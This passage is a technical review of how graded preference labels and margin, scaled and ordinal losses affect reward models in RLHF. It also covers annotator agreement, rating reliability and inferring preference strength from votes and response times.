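For Llama 2, Meta's researchers trained one helpfulness reward model without margins, one with small margins and one with large margins. They then measured how often each model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons.

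| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Overall accuracy rose by about half a percentage point. This gain could be due to chance, because the test set contained at most 14,000 pairs, which gives each overall figure a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The pattern across grades is more convincing. Accuracy improved most on the strongest grade, where the margin is largest, while large margins slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. Meta's researchers accepted that loss because they considered accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the chat model.

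Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale, but kept collecting grades. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose among four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained both the reward model and DPO only on pairs with the top two grades. Meta also made the prompts harder as the models improved, which may have helped maintain the supply of clear wins. It published no comparison with a model trained on all four grades, so the effect of this filtering isn't publicly known.

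One plausible reason the margin's benefit fades is that a large dataset already contains much of the same information. From over a million comparisons, a reward model can learn how consistently one kind of answer beats another, just as win–loss records are nearly enough to rank NBA teams after 82 games.

The Skywork developers also chose the plain loss for their reward models, because it consistently beat several alternatives on RewardBench. The margins they tested were preset rather than taken from annotators' grades, so the result is evidence against using margins in training but provides little evidence about the value of grades.

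### The same pairs under three losses

HelpSteer2 provides the cleanest test. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 6,766 pairs, once with each loss, and scored the resulting models on RewardBench. They then repeated the comparison starting from a model they had already trained by regression to predict helpfulness ratings of single answers.

| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
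|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Further training with the plain loss lowered its score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it. The margin and scaled losses use the same grades, so whether the grades helped depended on where they entered the formula.

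It isn't clear why scaling helped. The model may learn from the weights which differences are large, as Wang and colleagues suggest. But the weights also give a "slightly better" pair a third of the influence of a "much better" one, which makes the scaled loss a milder version of Meta's filter. If labels for slight preferences are the least reliable, reducing their influence would help even if the model learned nothing from the sizes. Weighting pairs by how well the annotators agreed, rather than by grade, would help separate the two explanations.

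The overall scores also average out some large differences within categories. When training started from the language model, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the plain loss on Chat-Hard, where both answers are fairly good, and 2.7 points higher on safety, but 1.9 points lower on reasoning. The Chat-Hard gain amounts to about 15 of 456 tasks. The overall score is the average of the four categories and has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so a 1.2-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

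Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which models to report. For each loss they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model, and kept the one with the best score. This inflates all the scores and makes the gaps between them partly due to chance. After submitting the paper, they learned that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with RewardBench. When they retrained their best scaled model without those prompts, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. That drop, whether caused by leakage or by ordinary variation between runs, is larger than the 0.3-point gap between the margin and plain losses in the second row. The scaled loss's lead is easier to believe because it appears from both starting points.

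Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest annotations were more than two grades apart. Putting those pairs back lowered their best scaled model's score by 1.0 point, as much as switching to the plain loss did. Using every annotation instead of the closest three lowered it by another 0.4. Grades help with this kind of cleaning because they distinguish a mild disagreement, in which two annotators each slightly prefer a different answer, from a serious one.

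Wang and colleagues also started from the regression model and trained it on grades they calculated by subtracting one answer's separate rating from the other's. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model alone. The regression model had already learned from those ratings, so they gave it no new information, unlike the direct comparisons.

### Ordinal regression against the older losses

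Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether learning the thresholds between grades works better than choosing margins or weights by hand. They trained three smaller models, based on Llama, Mistral and Zephyr, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, its 2025 successor, which uses the same seven grades from −3 to 3. They scored each model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which contains subtler errors and varies the style of the answers. The table shows each loss's average result across the 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark.

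| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best averages, but older losses beat every ordinal method in four settings. With Mistral, the scaled loss did so on RewardBench for both datasets, and the margin loss did so on RM-Bench with HelpSteer3. The largest gap was on RewardBench with Zephyr and HelpSteer2, where soft labels scored 80.7% and the symmetric ordered logit scored 76.8%.

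None of the older losses was consistently second best. A developer who trained with all three and kept whichever scored best in each setting would have come within 0.2 points of the ordered logit on average. That comparison favors the older losses, because the developer would be choosing by test score, but it suggests that ordinal regression's main advantage is needing less trial and error. Even that advantage is uncertain, because Afsharrad and colleagues tuned the threshold penalty and the thresholds' learning rate, choosing different penalties for different models and datasets, but describe no similar search over margins, weights or soft labels.

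Afsharrad and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed, and their results vary in ways that are hard to explain except by chance differences between training runs. The two versions of the ordered logit differ only in whether the model learns three thresholds or six. If preferences are symmetric, the six thresholds should come out nearly symmetric and the two models should perform about equally. Instead, the version with six scored more than three points lower on both benchmarks. They take this as support for symmetry, but three extra thresholds in a model with billions of weights seem unlikely to lower scores that much, and unstable training is at least as good an explanation.

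None of these losses helped much on subjects where the models were weak. On RM-Bench's code questions, where random guessing would score 50%, the best of the 36 trained models scored 57%.

### The fall in errors

All six losses in these experiments use the grades, so the table can compare ways of using them but can't show whether they help. Afsharrad and colleagues provide one comparison that can, between the plain loss and the symmetric ordered logit, using Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the model trained with the plain loss ranked 433 pairs wrongly, and the one trained with the ordered logit ranked 282 wrongly, or 35% fewer.

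These counts don't fit the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so 282 errors would mean 90.6% accuracy, but the main results give the ordinal model 84.3%. That figure weights the four categories equally, which explains only part of the difference. The category scores and task counts imply about 500 errors, which is more than the plain model's 433. The exact number depends on how the reasoning errors divide between mathematics and code, but it is at least about 400. The two analyses may have used different saved versions of the model, but until someone reconciles them, the 35% reduction in errors is weak evidence for graded labels.

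Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model's errors were 87% smaller than the plain model's. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer 3.83 higher than the better one on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. They conclude that the ordinal model errs only on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence, which would make it safer for reinforcement learning.

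But reward scores have no natural unit. Multiplying every score from the plain model by 0.13 would also make its errors 87% smaller, without changing how it ranks any pair. The two models' scores probably do differ in scale, because only the ordinal method has a threshold penalty that keeps its rewards small. In Afsharrad and colleagues' plots for HelpSteer3, the ordinal method's rewards on held-out pairs settle at about 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

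The largest errors were about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, a ratio of 8, and the ratio of the average errors is 7.6. These similar ratios are consistent with a change of units, which would shrink the largest and average errors by the same factor. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly, or rescale both models on held-out data and compare the probabilities they assign.

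### Predicting the grade itself

A reward model trained with thresholds can also predict which grade annotators will give. Afsharrad and colleagues report about 55% exact predictions and 85% within one grade on held-out HelpSteer3 data. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, the same method predicted 29.7% of grades exactly. The datasets differ, so this drop doesn't by itself show a failure to generalise. But the model did generalise poorly within HelpSteer2, where it predicted 60.2% of grades exactly on its training pairs, about twice its rate on the test pairs.

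For the older losses, Afsharrad and colleagues froze each trained model and then fitted thresholds to its reward gaps. The last row of the table is a baseline showing how a model would perform if it called every pair equal. It is calculated from the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues published.

| Method, HelpSteer2 | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
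| Ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Always "equal" | 22% | 55% | 1.40 |

The ordered logit beats the baseline, so it has learned something about the size of preferences. All three older losses do worse than calling every pair equal. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a developer has to learn the thresholds and rewards together. But these poor results may have more to do with how they fitted the thresholds. They used the training pairs, which the models had already trained on five times, and reward gaps on those pairs poorly predict gaps on new ones. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

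### What happens when the grades are wrong

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the symmetric ordered logit on HelpSteer2 labels they had corrupted. In one test they moved labels up or down by one grade, with equal probability. In the other they replaced labels with a random choice from the seven grades. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
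|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| All | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade did no visible harm. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the learned thresholds absorbing systematic bias, but upward and downward shifts were equally likely, so there was no systematic bias to absorb. A simpler explanation is that RewardBench tests only direction, and a one-grade shift never turns a win into a loss. "Slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie, and a label can gain a new direction only if it started as a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues could have tested their explanation by making every annotator exaggerate by one grade.

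The first column also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Its five scores don't fall steadily as the corruption increases. Their standard deviation is 1.5 points, close to the ordered logit's average lead of 1.7 points over the scaled loss on RewardBench.

Random labels do more damage because three of the seven grades favor the wrong response. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones reverses about 11% of the preferences. This lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points but did not lower the RM-Bench score. Performance held up fairly well even when half the labels were random. But Afsharrad and colleagues didn't run these tests with any other loss, so they can't show that graded labels make a reward model more robust than binary ones.

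### Grading single answers

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) tests a different kind of grade, which labels each answer good, normal or bad. Its basic model predicts ratings from 1 to 9 but learns only from wins and losses. A second version also learns from the labels, which push the model's probabilities towards the top, middle or bottom third of the scale.

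Adding the quality labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.7 points for models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. All four models improved by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong, but got worse on RewardBench, by up to 2.4 points. The researchers blame the labels, which came mostly from an AI system with light human correction.

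The results were better for role-play conversations because people assigned the quality levels more carefully. The researchers compared four methods on these conversations, using the same base model, and the table gives the share of pairs each method ranked correctly.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Margin loss | 71.0% | 75.3% |
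| Rating probabilities, no quality labels | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Rating probabilities with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

Quality information helped in every comparison here. The margin loss scored 0.6 and 1.5 points higher than the plain loss, and adding the labels raised the rating model's score by 0.8 and 1.4 points. The reported gains are larger on measures such as how often the top-scoring answer is "good", but those measures use the same categories that the model learned from the labels.

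Quality labels also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average mismatch fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. This measure doesn't depend on the units of the scores, as a raw reward gap does, but it does depend on the same three quality levels. The model got much better at sorting RewardBench answers into those levels but slightly worse at ranking them in pairs. That trade-off might suit a developer who wants to discard bad answers, but it would not suit one who wants to pick the best of several good answers.

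### From reward model to language model

A better reward model is useful only if it helps to train a better language model, and few experiments test this. Wang and colleagues used their three losses in DPO, again with the same data. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the plain, margin and scaled versions won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of the time, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard they won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%. These differences are far too small to rank the losses. The starting model scored 55.7% on Arena-Hard, so none of the three improved it there. Wang and colleagues still call the scaled version best, partly because of a small lead on MT-Bench, a test they also used to choose which saved models to keep.

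They used only their best scaled reward model for reinforcement learning, so there is no comparison with a plain one. The choice of algorithm made a large difference. With that reward model, PPO, the standard algorithm in early RLHF, scored 58.6% on Arena-Hard, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, scored 85.0%. PPO scored 49.3% with an older reward model, which had scored 88.8 on RewardBench compared with 94.1 for the newer one. This suggests that large improvements in a reward model carry over to the model trained with it, but the two reward models also differed in their base model and training data.

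Whitfill and Slocum's experiments with stated payments also went as far as a trained language model, and their gains on Arena-Hard were small too.

The spread of the rewards could matter even when accuracy doesn't change. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal language model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can cancel a uniform rescaling of the rewards by tuning β.

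An uneven change in the rewards is harder to cancel. Suppose three answers start out equally likely, β is 1, and the rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The trained model would give the best answer 67% of the time and the middle one 24%. If a margin loss pushes the scores into two clusters, making the rewards −1, 0.8 and 1, those figures become 51% and 42%. The order and total range are the same, but training favors the best answer over the middle one much less strongly. Meta's researchers published no test of how the clustering in Llama 2's rewards affected the chat model.

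### Current practice and the missing experiments

Developers still collect grades, as HelpSteer3 and Llama 3 show, but losses designed for them have remained peripheral. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert lists the margin loss under "other reward model variants", while generative reward models, in which a language model writes out its judgement, get a separate section. He also describes RLHF as just one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Those tasks require neither win–loss nor graded preference labels.

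Generative reward models don't necessarily make better use of human comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained several on the HelpSteer2 pairs. The best, trained only to name the preferred response, scored 90.0 on RewardBench, below even the model trained with the plain loss. Training it to write a justification as well lowered the score to 88.1.

Many newer judge models grade each answer themselves, so the graded scale is now in the model's output instead of the annotator's question, and detail can be lost there too. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, using only the most likely rating from 1 to 9 cut performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, largely because so many answers tied. Weighting each rating by its probability and averaging avoided this.

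None of these studies reports repeated runs of the same loss, though such runs would settle several of the open questions about graded labels. If scores vary by 1.5 points from run to run, as the noise tests suggest, each loss would need about five runs for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error.

These tests also train every loss on the same pairs, although a developer who doesn't ask for grades could collect more pairs in the same labeling time. If grading adds about as much time as stating a payment did for Whitfill and Slocum's labelers, HelpSteer2's 6,766 graded pairs should be compared with about 7,300 ungraded ones. An increase that small would probably not erase a one-point gain. Using one annotator per pair instead of three to five would save more time, but nobody has tested whether several times as many single, ungraded judgements would beat a smaller set of carefully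 checked grades.

The most useful missing experiment would train two reward models that differ only in whether they use the grades, then use each to train a large language model with reinforcement learning. Meta had more than a million graded comparisons and was in a good position to run this experiment, but it has published only its decision to drop the margin.

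## How reliably can people say how much better one answer is?

Graded labels can be no more accurate than people's reports of how strongly they prefer one answer, and those reports can be unreliable in three ways. A rater may make a mistake, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong grade. Two raters may see the same difference between answers but grade it differently. A rater may also have no settled preference, so her grade depends on what she happens to notice.

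### Same winners, different grades

Suppose Maya and Tom judge five pairs of answers and perceive exactly the same differences in quality. Maya switches from "slightly better" to "better" when the gap reaches 0.5, and to "much better" when it reaches 1. Tom switches at 1.5 and 3.

| Gap in favour of the winner | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| 0.8 | Better | Slightly better |
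| 1.2 | Much better | Slightly better |
| 2.0 | Much better | Better |
| 3.5 | Much better | Much better |

Maya and Tom agree on every winner but on only two of the five grades. If both label every pair, their average grades still put the gaps in the right order. But if only Maya labels the pair with a gap of 1.2 and only Tom labels the pair with a gap of 2.0, the smaller gap gets the higher grade. The scaled loss then gives the first pair a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 2. Win–loss labels would avoid this error.

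Real raters can differ even more. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people compare the same 600 pairs of AI-designed app screens. Each person picked a winner from each pair and called it "better" or "much better". About 76% of all choices were labeled "better", but the share ranged from 6% for one person to 99.5% for another.

On average, two people picked the same winner 62% of the time and gave exactly the same label 39% of the time. So when they agreed on the winner, they also agreed on the size of the margin about 62% of the time. Chance alone would produce nearly the same figure, because most labels were mild. One person's "much better" was therefore a weak predictor of whether another person would use that label.

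A person's grade was more informative about whether others would choose the same winner. Strong choices matched the majority's pick 78% of the time, and mild ones 67%. The grades were also more informative when pooled. Across 20 types of screen, people agreed more about the winner on the types that received more "much better" labels, with a correlation of 0.77. Taste in app design is quite personal, so agreement may well be higher for answers that differ in factual accuracy.

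People also differ on when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of AI answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed.

### Agreement in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues measured agreement on the HelpSteer2 grades with quadratic-weighted kappa:

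κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The formula squares the size of each disagreement, so a three-grade disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-grade disagreement.

| Labels included | Tasks discarded at this step | Weighted kappa |
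|---|---|---|
| All raw grades | None | 0.489 |
| Three closest grades, no more than two apart | 10% | 0.843 |
| Near-ties also removed | 22% | 0.878 |

Together, the two filters discarded about 30% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but it overstates how well annotators agree because the filters select labels that agree.

Labels with no information at all would also score well after this filtering. Suppose three people each choose one of the six grades at random. Their grades are no more than two apart in 60 of the 216 possible combinations. In those 60, weighted kappa is 0.83, and removing the near-ties raises it to 0.86. (If the six grades count as evenly spaced, with no gap at zero, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77.)

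The first filter would remove 72% of the random raters' tasks, but it removed only 10% of Wang and colleagues' tasks, so the real labels contain information. The small loss is partly due to the method, though, because some tasks had five annotators. At least three of any five must pick the same winner, and three grades for the same winner are never more than two apart, so the filter can't remove a task with five valid grades, however much the annotators disagree.

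The raw kappa of 0.489 is a better guide to a single annotator's reliability, but it mixes agreement on the winner with agreement on the size of the margin. Two annotators who agreed on the winner about 79% of the time and chose among the three sizes at random would get the same score. A more useful measure would be agreement on size among only the pairs where annotators chose the same winner.

The order of the responses may have affected the grades too. The second response led by 5.1 percentage points, and 3.7 of those points came from "slightly better" labels, which would make sense if order mostly affects close calls. But the annotators also favoured the second response by a similar amount in their separate helpfulness ratings, so the second responses may really have been a little better.

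The statistician Henry Scheffé described a way to separate these explanations in *An Analysis of Variance for Paired Comparisons* (1952). Judges grade each pair on a numerical scale, such as −3 to 3, and different judges see the two items in opposite orders. If x leads y by 1.2 on average when x comes first and by 0.6 when it comes second, the preference for x is 0.9 and the advantage of coming first is 0.3.

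Scheffé's analysis also tests whether the grades add up. If x leads y by 0.9 and y leads z by 0.8, x should lead z by 1.7. If the grades fail this test, a developer shouldn't treat them as distances. But in Scheffé's design each judge grades only one pair, so the analysis can't separate differences in how judges use the scale from other noise.

### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question shows how stable one person's judgement is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people took questions they had previously asked ChatGPT and compared an AI answer that drew on personal information about them with one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

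They chose the same side again for 34 of 46 "much better" labels (74%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" labels (59%). The other repeats were ties or reversals. This difference could easily arise by chance in a small sample, but it fits Meta's finding that its reward model agreed with annotators far less often on weak preferences than on strong ones. Because of the difference, the researchers tested their reward models only on "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 673 pairs with a winner.

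People can change their minds in three days, so a changed answer isn't always a slip. Two people can also disagree without either of them making a slip. Thirteen of Peng and colleagues' participants later explained their choices on the 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and they kept 92.7% of those choices. They could see their earlier choices, which probably discouraged changes, but the result still suggests that much of the disagreement came from stable differences in taste.

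### Grades without a settled preference

Survey researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a "non-attitude". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain many such answers. In one dataset, the same person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A routine greeting gives a rater little reason to prefer one score to another.

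People may also form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out in the wording. One annotator gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but 0 to a reworded version of much the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points on a 0–100 scale. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

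Ghafouri and colleagues simulated verdicts from panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The dataset, PluriHarms, has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to be the sum of both sets of changes. Removing inconsistent annotators alone would change about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would probably change some borderline verdicts too, so inconsistency may account for even less than that.

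The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. Someone who rates a mild prompt 20 and a serious prompt on the same theme 90 may look inconsistent even if both ratings were careful.

These are ratings of single prompts or replies, not comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better. The problem is more likely to affect comparisons on contested moral questions or between nearly identical answers. If raters have to choose in these cases, they will pick a winner, and their rating of how much better it is may mean nothing.

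### Scores, comparisons and graded comparisons

Instead of asking people how much they prefer one answer to another, a developer could have them score each answer separately and subtract the scores. But the resulting preferences may differ from those people give when they compare the answers directly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 workers score single answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. They combined three workers' judgements for each method, and the results matched on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

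The two methods picked opposite winners on only 14.2% of the pairs, and nearly all the other mismatches involved a tie under one method. People also disagreed about as much when they all did the same task. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the two methods under the same scoring. But the 63.1% figure compares combined verdicts on both sides, which should be less noisy than one worker's answers, so the wording of the question may still have some effect.

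In HelpSteer2, by contrast, preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences between separate helpfulness ratings. But the same annotators had rated both responses just before comparing them, so they may have tried to be consistent.

The question can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, then asked people to judge the chosen answers against a reference model's.

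| Reward model trained on | Gain in win rate, people compare answers | Gain in win rate, people score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Training on comparisons looks much better when people compare the answers, but that advantage disappears when they score them.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, also found problems with scoring items separately. Workers rated how positive 3,207 words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. When the same worker rated a term twice, the score changed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. Scores changed more often when the gap between the two ratings was longer.

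Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the rating scale with best–worst scaling, in which workers see four terms and pick the most positive and the most negative. Those two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons. A term's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative. They then split each method's annotations into random halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

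The difference was largest for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. But for each best–worst annotation, a worker must consider four terms and make two choices. Reading four long AI answers would take far more time than reading four short phrases, so the saving might not apply to AI answers.

Comparing documents was faster and more accurate than scoring them in a test with 51 lawyers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers compared documents in pairs on some tasks and scored them against a detailed list of criteria on others. Their comparisons favoured the document intended to be better 67% of the time, while their scores did so 54% of the time. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median scoring took 4.7 minutes.

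The better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up that reversed which document was longer, then estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Longer legal documents may be more thorough, but the lawyers may also have used length as a shortcut.

Direct tests of graded against win–loss comparisons are rarer. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) had five annotators choose between two options and another five use a five-point scale. Annotators using the five-point scale took 17% longer per example (52.8 seconds versus 45.2). Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported a smaller increase, 6–10%, from adding a payment question.

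Agreement between Du's annotators was 0.72 when they used a five-point scale and 0.67 when they chose between two options. When they repeated the task a week later, agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.76 and 0.73. Differences this small are weak evidence with only five people in each group. The scores for five options and two also aren't comparable without a correction for chance, and Du doesn't describe one.

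Psychologists have tested graded comparisons more thoroughly, in personality questionnaires that ask which of two statements describes a person better. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024) reports that comparisons with four or five options were about as reliable as rating scales with the same number of options, but comparisons with two options were less reliable than ratings. People showed a moderate tendency to choose the extremes when they had four options and a weaker one when they had five.

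Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, simulated 960 conditions and found that more response options generally made scores more reliable. But personality researchers combine one person's answers to measure that person, whereas a reward model combines many people's answers to score the items they compare, so differences between raters can cause more problems for a reward model.

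### What a model can correct

A single set of learned thresholds can account for habits that all raters share. If everyone says "much better" at small gaps, the threshold for that grade moves closer to zero. Asymmetric thresholds can account for a constant order effect. But a single set can't account for the difference between Maya and Tom.

Separate thresholds for each rater can account for differences in how raters use the grading scale, provided the developer records who gave each label and each rater labels enough pairs. The raters must also see similar mixes of pairs, or the model needs another way to compare their scales, such as some pairs that they all label. Otherwise, a rater's mild grades might only mean that the answers in their pairs were closer in quality. Dividing each rater's grades by their standard deviation has the same weakness.

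Neither method can recover distinctions that a rater never made. Maya gives the same grade to gaps of 1.2 and 3.5, so we can't separate them from her grade alone. The participant in Peng and colleagues' study who used the mild grade for 99.5% of pairs supplied little more than win–loss data.

Random slips average out over many labels, but they make reward gaps look smaller. Suppose people prefer one answer 95% of the time but click the wrong answer in 5% of comparisons. The recorded share falls to 90.5%, and Bradley–Terry estimates the gap as 2.25 instead of 2.94. A model can correct for this if the error rate is known. If some raters slip more than others, it needs a separate error rate for each. The artificial-noise tests on HelpSteer2 suggest that a reward model can still rank answers fairly well with many random errors, but they don't show that it estimates the size of the gaps correctly.

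Adjusting the thresholds can't make a non-attitude informative. If a rater always answers at random, a model with a separate noise level for each rater can learn to give her answers no weight. But a rater may have firm views about computer code and none about greetings, so the noise level has to depend on the question as well as the rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person, which would add about 5% to the cost at the lower rate. That should be enough to identify very unreliable annotators, but not to detect smaller differences in reliability. If someone gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, the standard error of that 70% consistency rate is about 10 percentage points.

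Repeating questions also can't reveal a bias that a person applies every time. If all the raters favour longer answers, or take "helpful" to mean "polite", they may agree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Collecting more labels from them would only train the reward model to reproduce that bias more precisely.

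## Can preference strength be found without asking for a number?

People use grades inconsistently, so several groups of researchers have tried to infer preference strength instead from how many annotators agree, how quickly a person chooses, which of two preferences the person calls stronger, and how far apart an already trained reward model scores two answers. In the most careful test so far, using agreement between annotators improved a reward model, but using response time did not. However, measuring agreement required four annotations for every pair, and the measure included the annotators' own grades.

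### Counting votes

If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the share who prefer one answer determines the gap in latent strength between the two answers, but four votes measure that share only roughly. Four annotators would all pick the same answer 25% of the time if 70% of people preferred it, 66% of the time if 90% did, and 96% of the time if 99% did. A 4–0 vote therefore doesn't prove that the majority is large, and it can't distinguish a 99% majority from a 99.9% one. Votes also measure how widely people share a preference, which may differ from how strong it is, as in Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example.

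### Why a quick choice can mean a strong preference

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person comparing two answers gathers noisy evidence, and a running total of that evidence drifts towards the better answer at a speed equal to the reward gap. She chooses when the total reaches a in favour of one answer or the other, where a is the amount of evidence she demands. A large gap gets her there sooner. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas:

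P(better answer chosen) = σ(2a × gap)

average decision time = a × tanh(a × gap) / gap

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and the average time is a² when the gap is zero. The first formula is Bradley–Terry on a different scale. In the table, a is 1. The last column compares how much Fisher information about the gap comes from the choice alone with how much comes from the choice and its time together. In this model, the information from both together equals the average decision time.

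| Gap | Better answer chosen | Average decision time | Information kept by the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 55% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 15% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.5% |

Increasing the gap between two options from 2 to 4 barely changes which one people choose, but it halves their decision time. At a gap of 4, one timed choice gives as much information as about 186 untimed ones. When the options are equal, decision time adds no information because, unlike a points margin, it doesn't show which side is ahead.

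*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies the same model to training reward models. If a choice counts as +1 or −1 and a is 1, the gap equals the average choice divided by the average time. Most datasets have only one choice per pair, so a developer must estimate the average time from similar pairs, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the reward. The paper's loss function starts from rough estimates of the reward and the time, and corrects for them so that small errors in either have much smaller effects on the final reward. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the reward model learns from choices alone, but only linearly when it also learns from times.

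*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model can't always adapt to an unfamiliar person's preferences from win–loss choices alone, but can if it also has response times. The proof assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model and that several annotators share exactly the same preferences.

The experimental evidence is more limited. Sawarni and colleagues used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images. Li and colleagues ran simulations based on three real datasets and found that response times helped most when preferences were strong.

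### What else takes time

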